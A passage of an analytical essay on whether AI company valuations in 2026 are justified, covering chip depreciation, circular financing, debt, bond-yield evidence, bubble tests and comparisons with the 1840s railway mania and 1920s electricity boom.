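Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life, so a longer assumed life makes current profit look higher. Google depreciates servers over six years and data centres over seven to 40 years. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years.

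The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Damodaran raises a similar worry in The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*, where he says that companies will take ten years to depreciate infrastructure that could be obsolete after five. The ten-year figure fits buildings and chips combined better than chips alone, which Google depreciates over six years.

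The accounting life a firm assigns to its equipment doesn't directly affect a discounted cash flow valuation, which counts only cash, but it can badly distort a price-earnings ratio, especially while spending is rising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter but spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, including about $33 billion on servers and networks (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Most of the build-out's cost therefore hasn't reached the income statement yet, whichever life is correct. If Alphabet kept buying servers and networks at that rate, their depreciation would reach $33 billion a quarter within six years. The increase alone would cut its current operating profit of $40.6 billion by about 60% unless revenue grew to match.

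Rental prices are better evidence than accounting rules because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. Renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, cost around $8 an hour in 2023 and less than $3 by 2025. That fall supports Burry, although a severe shortage had raised the 2023 price. But CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company had rented out all its A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020. When one contract for H100s ended, CoreWeave found a new customer at 95% of the original price. Intrator has an obvious interest in saying that chips last, but renting out every chip of a five-year-old model is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years.

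Computing capacity has become scarcer in 2026. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term capacity in the third quarter than for comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late. As long as labs can't get enough new chips, they will rent old ones. If supply catches up, owners may replace working chips early because new ones do more with the same electricity. So the rental evidence supports a useful life of five or six years during a shortage, but it can't show how long owners would keep using chips in a glut.

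### Suppliers who fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and CoreWeave, for example, while CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI. Critics worry that such deals inflate demand. Amazon's deal with Anthropic in April 2026 shows how the money moves:

1. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
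2. Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference.
3. Amazon added the promise to its backlog of contracted sales. By Sean's calculation, it made up about 19% of the cloud business's $578 billion backlog in September.
4. Amazon builds the data centres. As it delivers the capacity, Anthropic pays and Amazon records revenue.
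5. Anthropic uses the capacity to serve customers and train models. If its value rises, so does the value of Amazon's shares in it.

Amazon's investment can fund at most $25 billion of the $110 billion, or 23%. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was well above its compute bill of $9.9 billion, so customers currently pay for its compute. Those customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply and fund Anthropic, but revenue from thousands of other businesses makes a purely circular explanation implausible. The criticism of circular funding applies better to a lab whose revenue doesn't cover its compute.

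The loop also creates a subtler problem by tying the companies' fortunes together. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose revenue, part of its backlog and some of the value of its Anthropic shares at once. Changes in the value of shareholdings have already affected Alphabet's profit. Its third-quarter profit included an $8.7 billion loss on shareholdings, which Lango attributed to its stake in SpaceX, compared with securities gains of $10.9 billion a year earlier. Adding up these companies' market values makes the industry look safer than it is, because part of each company's value is a claim on another.

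### From cash to debt

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion for the four largest spenders over the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, having announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion in equity. Lango called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem". Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, which supports his view, but strong demand does not guarantee a good return on the equipment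 that serves it.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." The largest companies' accounts suggest that they can pay for much of the build-out themselves, but no longer all of it. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations produced $127 billion, almost as much as the $132 billion it spent on property and equipment. According to Gerut, its capital expenditure should reach $300 billion in 2027. At this year's rate, its operations would produce about $170 billion. Alphabet could easily borrow the remaining $130 billion, but few smaller companies could.

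Labs use debt more indirectly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for Google chips that Anthropic will use. A company created for the deal borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits when labs install more of these chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

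Lenders receive 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom protects and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The unprotected debt is also riskier because it is repaid last, so Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to slow the build-out soon. That seems right for late 2026, but labs can borrow for unprofitable projects too, so their access to loans doesn't show that the build-out will be profitable. Broadcom's guarantee is also least reliable when lenders would need it, because a slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably hurt Broadcom's sales too.

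Borrowing leaves the revenue the equipment has to earn unchanged, but it makes payments harder to postpone and spreads losses to people who never bought AI shares. Damodaran expects an AI crash to hurt more than the dot-com crash because lenders as well as shareholders would lose money.

### How much of the benefit inventors keep

Even a technology that easily repays its cost may leave little for its inventors. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

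Nordhaus didn't trace individual inventions. He used data on productivity, costs and profits across non-farm businesses to estimate how much of each productivity gain became profit above the normal return on capital. Companies kept about 7% of a gain at first, and competition eroded that profit by roughly 20% a year. If an invention saves $100 a year forever, the share of its value that the innovator keeps is approximately

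$$0.07\times\frac{r}{r+0.20}$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. At 9%, the result is 2.2%.

That figure is discouraging for Anthropic. The company's listing price requires about $190 billion of profit in 2036, or $150 billion in today's money. If Anthropic kept 2.2% of the benefit from its products, that benefit would have to be $6.8 trillion a year in today's money to produce the required profit. The economists' overall forecast implies that AI will add about $7.2 trillion to world output by then, if the whole world gains as much as the United States does. If Anthropic kept 7%, the share companies keep at first, the benefit would have to be $2.1 trillion a year.

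Nordhaus's estimate is an average, and some companies keep a larger share, such as drug companies with patents or software companies whose customers can't easily leave. His data also end before Google and Facebook became highly profitable. A lab that releases a better model every few months might keep its profits from eroding, but it has to pay for each new model. The 2.2% figure is a sensible starting point for an industry with many competitors, and investors need specific reasons to expect a particular company to do much better.

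### Chipmakers, clouds, labs and customers

So far chipmakers have kept the most profit. Early in 2026 Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, so production costs took only about a quarter of its revenue. The higher that margin, the more its customers could save by using other chips. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, and Forlini describes software that sends each job to a suitable chip. If more labs use several suppliers, competition should reduce chip prices, which would benefit cloud companies and labs.

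Cloud companies are also doing well. Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36.2% on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter. That margin depends on Google spreading the cost of its servers over six years, and on a shortage of capacity that lets owners charge high prices. A data centre is easier to copy than a leading model, so the margin is likely to shrink once the shortage ends.

Damodaran compares AI labs with Spotify, which pays for every song its users play, whereas Netflix can spread the fixed cost of a film over more subscribers. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so profit margins may not rise much as sales grow. But Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. Developing new models cost far more, so in that respect Anthropic looks more like Netflix, though its models go out of date within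 months.

Anthropic would be extremely profitable if it could stop developing models and keep its customers, but competitors make that impossible. Its total compute bill rose 77% in the third quarter while revenue rose 47%, which raised compute from 48% to 58% of revenue. Part of the increase came from expensive short-term rentals, so one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

Open-weight models limit what labs can charge. Their developers publish the trained models for anyone to run, so hosting companies compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day as investors reacted to how cheaply DeepSeek had built its models.

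A lab can still charge more for a better model, but only as much more as the improvement is worth to the customer. Suppose completing a task is worth $100. An open-weight model costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a lab's model succeeds 80% of the time. The lab's model is worth an extra $20 on average, so the lab can charge at most $22. If the open-weight model improves to 75%, that limit drops to $7, even though the lab's model hasn't changed.

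A lab's revenue therefore depends on its lead over cheaper models as well as on how capable AI is. If open-weight models stay six months behind, faster progress could help the lab by making those six months a larger gap in ability. But if AI becomes good enough for most office work and customers stop caring about further improvements, the lead loses its value. The token price index that New Constructs cites was already falling fast in 2026.

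Companies that build products on other firms' models may keep even less profit. According to a commentary in Fortune, many AI companies have gross margins between the low teens and the twenties, compared with 70% to 80% for traditional software.

The share of AI's benefit that customers keep depends on how much of the apparent benefit is real. At the software company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month, and using AI raised output by about 46%. If a developer costs $15,000 a month and the extra output is worth as much per unit as the rest, the benefit is $6,900 a month, and Anthropic's revenue is 12% of it. At a 27.5% margin, Anthropic would keep 3.4% of the benefit as profit, not far from Nordhaus's average. But if only a sixth of the extra output ends up in finished products, the benefit falls to $1,150, and Anthropic collects 74% of it. Anthropic would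 then have almost no room to raise prices or sell more, whereas it has plenty if all the extra output is useful.

### When better AI lowers share prices

AI companies can also profit at the expense of other companies, so faster AI progress doesn't raise every share price. In early February 2026, software and data companies' shares fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Bloomberg estimated that software, data and financial companies lost about $285 billion in market value on 3 February. Investors feared that customers would use AI to write their own software, or would employ fewer people and so need fewer software licences.

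A company's shares can fall even if its profits don't. Suppose investors expect a software company's cash to grow by 6% a year and use a 9% cost of capital. The company is then worth 33 times next year's cash. If AI leads them to expect 3% growth instead, the company is worth 17 times next year's cash, about half as much.

Later that month Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, extended the argument to the whole economy. Its report, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, was written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI works extremely well and companies replace highly paid office workers with it. Those workers spend less and begin to default on their mortgages, and businesses that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak.

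US shares fell on 23 February, the first trading day after the report spread widely. Companies that investors considered exposed to AI fell, such as IBM and the software company Datadog, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the cleaning-products maker Clorox rose. News about tariffs also worried investors that day, so the report explains only part of the fall.

Critics, including the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied that higher productivity normally lowers prices and raises real incomes, and that companies would replace workers more slowly if heavy demand made computing power expensive. Citrini's scenario also looks extreme next to economists' forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect unemployment of about 6%, and they expect workers' share of output in 2030 to be only three percentage points lower than if progress is slow. Citrini's scenario requires much faster job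 losses and a government that does little about them.

Citrini's conclusion about share prices could be partly right even if the recession it describes never happens. The highest estimates of AI revenue depend on companies paying for AI with money they now spend on staff. Damodaran calls this scenario the "AI fever dream" and thinks half of white-collar workers would lose their jobs if it came true. Many of those workers are customers of other listed companies, so the outcome that best justifies Anthropic's price could lower the value of a fund that owns the whole market.

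## Reading investors' beliefs from interest rates and share prices

Investors who expect AI to transform the economy have reason to save and borrow differently, as well as to change their holdings of AI shares. Changes in saving and borrowing would move government bond yields, so economists have used those yields to infer what investors expect from AI. This method does not require working out which companies will keep the profit. Economists have also studied share prices, but a high share price can reflect high expected profit, fear of AI or a bubble.

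### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in 2040 has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2040 has no reason to save for later years. If enough people hold either belief, lenders become scarce and interest rates have to rise to attract them.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this reasoning into a test of what investors believe. In the simplest version, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

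$$r=d+\frac{g}{s}$$

where $d$ is impatience (the yearly rate at which people discount the future for its own sake), $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $s$ is people's willingness to shift spending over time. A yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience, so it adds to $d$.

If $d$ is 1% and $s$ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. When $s$ is 1, a person who spends 10% more values an extra dollar about 10% less. A lender who expects to spend 10% more next year therefore wants about 10% in interest because the repaid dollars will be worth less to them, plus 1% for waiting.

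Economists usually put $s$ somewhere between 0.2 and 2, which makes a large difference to the result:

| Willingness to shift spending ($s$) | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

Even at the top of that range, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would raise real rates by four percentage points, which would be hard to miss. But a high rate could mean that investors expected either wealth or extinction. With growth still at 2%, a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by about two points.

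Past data give the relation some support. Chow and colleagues found that high yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Yields also rose with growth forecasts in a larger set of countries. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few separate ten-year periods to compare, and growth did not come near 10% in any of them.

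Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises both companies' future cash, which pushes prices up, and the interest rate at which investors discount that cash, which pushes them down. For a company whose cash grows as fast as the economy, value is next year's cash divided by $r-g$. If $s$ is 1, $r-g$ equals $d$ at any growth rate, so a boom adds nothing to the share price. If $s$ is below 1, a boom lowers the price. AI companies could still gain if their cash grew faster than the economy.

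### What today's yields can rule out

Chow and colleagues first proposed the test in an essay in early 2023, in which they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors were right that transformative AI was decades away, or they were badly underestimating it.

Rates are higher now. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026. If investors expect inflation of 2.5% a year, the real rate is about 2.5%. With $d$ at 1% and $s$ at 1, that corresponds to annual growth of 1.5% per person, which is quite ordinary.

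This is strong evidence that most bond investors don't expect explosive growth within ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they think it possible. Suppose investors are unsure whether growth will be 2% or 10% a year for the whole life of a bond. The table shows the real rate they would want, with the same $d$ and $s$.

| Chance of 10% growth | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
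|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11% | 11% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth raises the thirty-year interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A bond's payment would be worth little to investors if explosive growth had made them enormously rich, so the price they will pay today depends mostly on the slow-growth outcome.

Many other forces can move yields by that much. In early December, traders thought the Federal Reserve was about to raise its own rate. The 2.5% figure also depends on a guess about expected inflation. Yields on inflation-linked bonds don't depend on that guess, but they include compensation for uncertainty about future rates and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, whether or not the data centres will make the economy grow faster.

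Ordinary bond yields are consistent with the price of Anthropic's shares, because that price doesn't depend on explosive economic growth. An investor can believe that Anthropic will earn $920 billion of revenue in 2036 and still buy a ten-year bond at 5%.

Expected growth may not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point, since an extra dollar can stay useful however rich people become if growth brings valuable new goods. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save more to afford it. People who care mainly about being richer than their neighbours would also have no reason to save less when everyone's income rises.

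Two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, show how much the answer depends on who gains from AI. The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI will take over all labour and that people will control it in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Everyone therefore wants capital, and bonds have to pay much more to compete with it. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

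Maresca (2026) finds nearly the opposite. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. If Anthropic's cost of capital were 20%, it would need about $2.2 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify its listing price. Investors could therefore expect explosive growth even when bond yields are low, but those low yields wouldn't make AI share prices easier to justify.

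### Bond yields around AI model releases

Changes in yields just after AI news may be more informative than their level, because slower forces such as population growth barely change within a few weeks. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 15 release events in 2023 and 2024. They found that US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points from their level 15 trading days before each release, and that the fall lasted for at least 15 trading days afterwards.

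*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a revised paper from July 2026, replaced those results. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on bonds of some maturities fell by an average of more than 0.10 percentage points from their level 30 days before a release, and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

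Yields began to fall before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern by comparing the release dates with random dates from the same calendar years. The falls were statistically significant at many maturities. They persisted, though sometimes with less statistical certainty, when the researchers left out up to three releases or controlled for economic news.

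The researchers then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. A release counted as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around its release, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around good news. The fall around bad news was smaller and not statistically significant.

Both results count against the simple interest-rate test, which predicts that good news about AI will raise yields. Taken literally, the test implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. If the effects of all 30 releases lasted, they would have lowered expected yearly growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. Three years of rapidly improving AI are unlikely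 to have made investors that pessimistic.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, under which yields can fall even though investors expect faster growth:

- AI news may enrich shareholders while making other households fear for their incomes, so that those households want safer savings.
- The gains may go to wealthy people, who save a large part of any extra income and buy bonds with some of it.
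- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances, which would make its bonds safer.

The data can't show which of these is right. The last one would also make the bonds a poor measure of growth expectations, because their price would respond to the borrower's finances.

A wider set of releases makes the result look weaker still. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The sample contains 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025. Over the 30 trading days around a release, 30-year yields moved as follows:

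| Type of model | Ordinary government bonds | Inflation-linked bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 0.13 to 0.18 points | Down 0.07 to 0.10 points |
| Open-weight | Up 0.11 to 0.15 points | Up 0.07 to 0.09 points |

When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. The difference between open and closed models was more robust than the rise around open models alone. Inflation-linked yields moved only about half to two-thirds as much as ordinary yields, so part of the effect was probably a change in expected inflation.

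Investors may think that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that many more companies will borrow to use such models. But open and closed models use similar technology, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference between strong and weak models. Releases also had much the same effect whether they moved forecasts of general AI earlier or later, whereas Andrews and Farboodi's revised study found a clear difference between the two. The two papers use different samples and periods, but a reliable signal of investors' beliefs shouldn't depend so much on which releases a researcher includes.

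These studies are therefore reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but weak evidence of what they expect it to do. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending instead. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of its model, the scale of AI investment and industry forecasts together imply that companies expect high but very uncertain economic growth. But a cloud company may also build data centres to stop customers leaving for a rival, so it could spend more than its growth forecast alone would justify.

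### Buying AI shares as insurance

An investor might pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. For example, a programmer who could lose her job to AI can buy shares in the companies whose AI could replace her. The shares may do badly if she keeps her job and still has a salary, but they may be worth far more if she loses it and needs the money.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, builds a model of this motive. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the main example, it has these effects:

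1. Total consumption in the economy rises by 50%.
2. The typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before ($0.5\times1.5=0.75$).
3. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends grow 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends grow only 1.2-fold.
4. Because the household is poorer, it values an extra dollar more. At the level of risk aversion in the example, a dollar is worth $1/0.75^4$, or about 3.2 times as much as before.

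The table shows what investors would then pay for each dollar of yearly dividends, if a singularity never causes extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |

Some of the difference reflects higher expected dividends. If investors valued a dollar after a singularity no more than a dollar without one, the model's prices at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would be about $11.80 and $9.70, a ratio of 1.2. The rest comes from the insurance motive. Extinction risk weakens that motive, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, the ratio at the same 1% yearly chance would be 1.7.

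Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. In this model, investors similarly accept a lower average return on AI shares because the shares act as insurance. A high share price could therefore reflect the value of that insurance rather than high expected profits or a bubble. If so, someone who buys the shares without needing the insurance is probably getting a poor deal.

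AI shares insure workers against losing their incomes only if AI companies keep large profits when that happens. If competition passes most of the benefit to customers, the shares could fall along with wages. Also, the people who set share prices may be wealthy investors who depend little on a salary and so have less to insure.

The motive also depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy much AI equity. Founders and early backers own much of it, and some of the companies that would benefit don't exist yet. In the model, the premium largely disappears if investors can trade all AI equity. Anthropic's listing made a little more of it tradable.

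Chen offers little evidence that the motive matters in practice. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, but faster growth in technology companies' earnings could explain it just as well.

AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 generated most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and the agents wrote and revised the text until it passed most of the tests. Chen chose the best of five drafts, corrected some errors by hand and wrote the preface, where he warns that one of the paper's three propositions is incorrect as written because of a mistake in his outline. That proposition is about whether households would want to block AI development, so the mistake doesn't affect the prices in the table, which readers can recompute from the paper's formulas.

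### Testing for explosive prices

Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles from prices alone. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, explain the theory by splitting a share price into a part that future cash supports and a bubble part. The bubble part pays no cash, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow at their required return. If that return is 10% a year, a $10 bubble has to grow to $11 next year and about $26 in ten years. If the part that cash supports grows more slowly, the bubble becomes a larger fraction of the price, and the whole price grows at an increasing rate.

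The usual test compares each day's price $x_t$ with the previous day's:

$$x_t=\mu+\delta x_{t-1}+u_t$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant and $u_t$ is an unpredictable shock. Ordinary share prices behave roughly as if $\delta$ were 1, so a share's price level doesn't help predict the size of its next move. If $\delta$ is above 1, the expected rise gets larger as the price gets higher, which statisticians call explosive growth. With $\delta$ at 1.01 and $\mu$ at zero, a $100 share tends to gain $1 the next day and a $200 share $2.

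*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) applied a version of this test to 12 companies, using daily prices from 2018 to 2026. It re-estimated $\delta$ each day with one more day of data. It counted a bubble as starting when the result stayed above a threshold for two months, and as ending when the result stayed below a second threshold for one month.

Sarkar and Wells's main improvement on older tests is to adjust for changes in volatility. Older tests assume that the typical size of daily shocks stays the same. But AI shares go through calm and turbulent periods, and a run of large price moves in a turbulent period can look like explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells also set the threshold for the start of a bubble by simulating volatile prices without bubbles. For 2022 to 2026, the older test classified 11 of the 12 shares as explosive, while the corrected test classified six.

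| Share or index | Explosive period according to the corrected test |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | From September 2025 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025 |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025 |
| Nasdaq index | April 1995 to September 2000; none from 2020 to 2026 |

The episodes at TSMC, Alphabet and Micron were still under way when the data ended in the first half of 2026. The dates are approximate, since elsewhere the paper puts Nvidia's episode between January and August 2024.

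The evidence for bubbles is tentative. The thresholds would wrongly flag about one ordinary share in ten, so one or two of the six might be false alarms. Micron is the only company whose 95% confidence interval for $\delta$ lies entirely above 1, so the data for the other five are still compatible with ordinary price movements.

Even a correct signal is of limited use to an investor. According to the test, Nvidia's bubble ended in September 2024, but the company's value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The test detected the dot-com bubble in April 1995, but the Nasdaq kept rising for almost five more years. Even its lowest point after the crash, in 2002, was higher than its level when the signal appeared.

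The test's basic weakness is that profits can grow explosively too. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and a share price that kept pace would have looked like a bubble. Nobody can yet run the test on Anthropic, because its shares have traded for only a few weeks.

Wang and Chen suggest testing the price-to-sales ratio, or the gap between the price and an analyst's estimate of value, instead of the price alone. They would combine the results with measures of hype, new share sales and how quickly data centres pay for themselves, and judge chips, cloud computing, models and applications separately. The plan is sensible, but they don't carry it out. Their conclusion that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics" is a judgement based on other people's evidence.

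### How often steep rises end in crashes

Economists can look at what happened after earlier steep rises in share prices, rather than ask whether a price is justified. Greenwood, Shleifer and You did this for industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

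Yet average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, so the industries that avoided a crash must have done very well. For example, if half the industries lost 40% and the normal two-year return was 20%, the other half would have to gain 80% to keep the average normal. An investor who sold after every steep rise would have avoided the crashes but missed the gains.

According to Wang and Chen's summary, crashes were more likely when prices were volatile and companies were selling many new shares. Companies have sold many new shares in 2026, through the SpaceX and Anthropic listings and Alphabet's share sales. China's STAR 50 index has already fallen far enough to count as a crash by the study's definition.

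Forty cases is a small sample, though, and several probably belong to the same booms, so the crash rate of about half is only a rough guide for AI.

### The joint-test problem

The study is named after the economist Eugene Fama, who has long doubted that anyone can reliably identify bubbles. He pointed out that every test of whether a price is wrong assumes a model of the right price. If the actual price differs from the model's, either could be wrong. Economists call this the joint-test problem.

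The choice of model can determine whether Anthropic looks overpriced. The company was priced at $2.1 trillion on 3 December. Suppose two analysts both expect it to have $920 billion of revenue in 2036, and both use the margin and final multiple from the earlier reverse valuation. The first thinks that investors should earn 9.74% a year, values the company at $1.5 trillion and concludes that the shares are 40% too expensive. The second thinks that investors accept 6% because the shares insure them against losing their jobs to AI, and so values the company at $2.1 trillion and concludes that the shares are fairly priced.

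Waiting ten years wouldn't settle their argument. If the forecast came true and the shares returned 6% a year, the first analyst would say buyers had overpaid, and the second would say buyers had received the return they wanted.

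## Comparing AI with how earlier technologies were priced

Railways, electricity, radio and the internet all had booms in share prices, and their later profits are on record. In each case investors were right that the technology would matter, but most of those who bought near the peak lost money, for reasons that varied.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and the older lines were profitable. The Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, had paid dividends of 9% to 10% a year since 1835. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), promoters promised that a typical new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year.

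The new lines cost 50% to 100% more than that, and most brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5% to 5% of the construction cost instead of 10%, and running costs still had to come out of it. Government bonds paid about 3% with almost no risk.

The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, followed the companies already running trains in 1843. Their shares rose 72% by August 1845, but by the end of 1850 they were 27% below where they had started. Including dividends, shareholders earned about 7% in total over those eight years, compared with 57% at other large companies.

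Passengers and freight did arrive, and receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44% from 1847 to 1850, but the length of their track rose 110%. The established companies built more lines because new ones threatened them with competition, and these additions earned less than their old lines. Cloud companies that build data centres partly to keep customers from leaving are in a similar position.

British railway investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices did. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) puts the equivalent for the US economy when he wrote at over $1 trillion, or roughly 7% of GDP. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP. Railway spending kept rising after the shares fell because investors had bought new shares in instalments and still owed most of the money. AI companies'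 leases and purchase commitments could also keep spending rising after share prices fall, so record spending on data centres is poor evidence that share prices are safe.

Accounting hid the problem for a while. Shares sold to fund a new branch earned no dividends until the whole branch was finished. A railway with 100 miles of track might be building 200 more. Once 250 miles were open, it counted the profit from all 250 but paid dividends only on the shares that had funded 150. Profit per share looked up to two-thirds higher than it would once the branch was finished. Depreciation causes a similar delay today, since most of the cost of new AI equipment hasn't reached the income statement yet.

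Odlyzko argues that railway investors should have known better, because they ignored trustworthy figures on demand for transport in a "collective hallucination". Campbell is more forgiving. He compared share prices with the dividends that companies went on to pay, in each of 417 weeks. Railways looked overpriced relative to other companies in 80 of those weeks when judged by current dividends alone, in none when he allowed for the next two years of dividend growth, and in 41 when he allowed for six years.

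Railway investors forecast the next two years fairly well but did not foresee the collapse that followed. When Anthropic listed, its investors based their valuation on forecast revenue for 2028, which is also two years away. Much of the computing capacity that AI companies have ordered will arrive after 2028.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, ended better. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investors put in the equivalent of about $2 trillion for the United States. The boom was wildly speculative and its first phase collapsed, but the lines succeeded and investors made money. That success helped make the promises of the 1840s believable.

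### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

Shares in US power companies boomed in the 1920s, when electricity was already 40 years old as a technology. The companies raised their generating capacity from 12.7 million kilowatts in 1920 to 32.4 million in 1930, and the share of homes with electricity rose from about 35% to 68%. Investors expected local monopolies with steadily growing demand, and they were mostly right.

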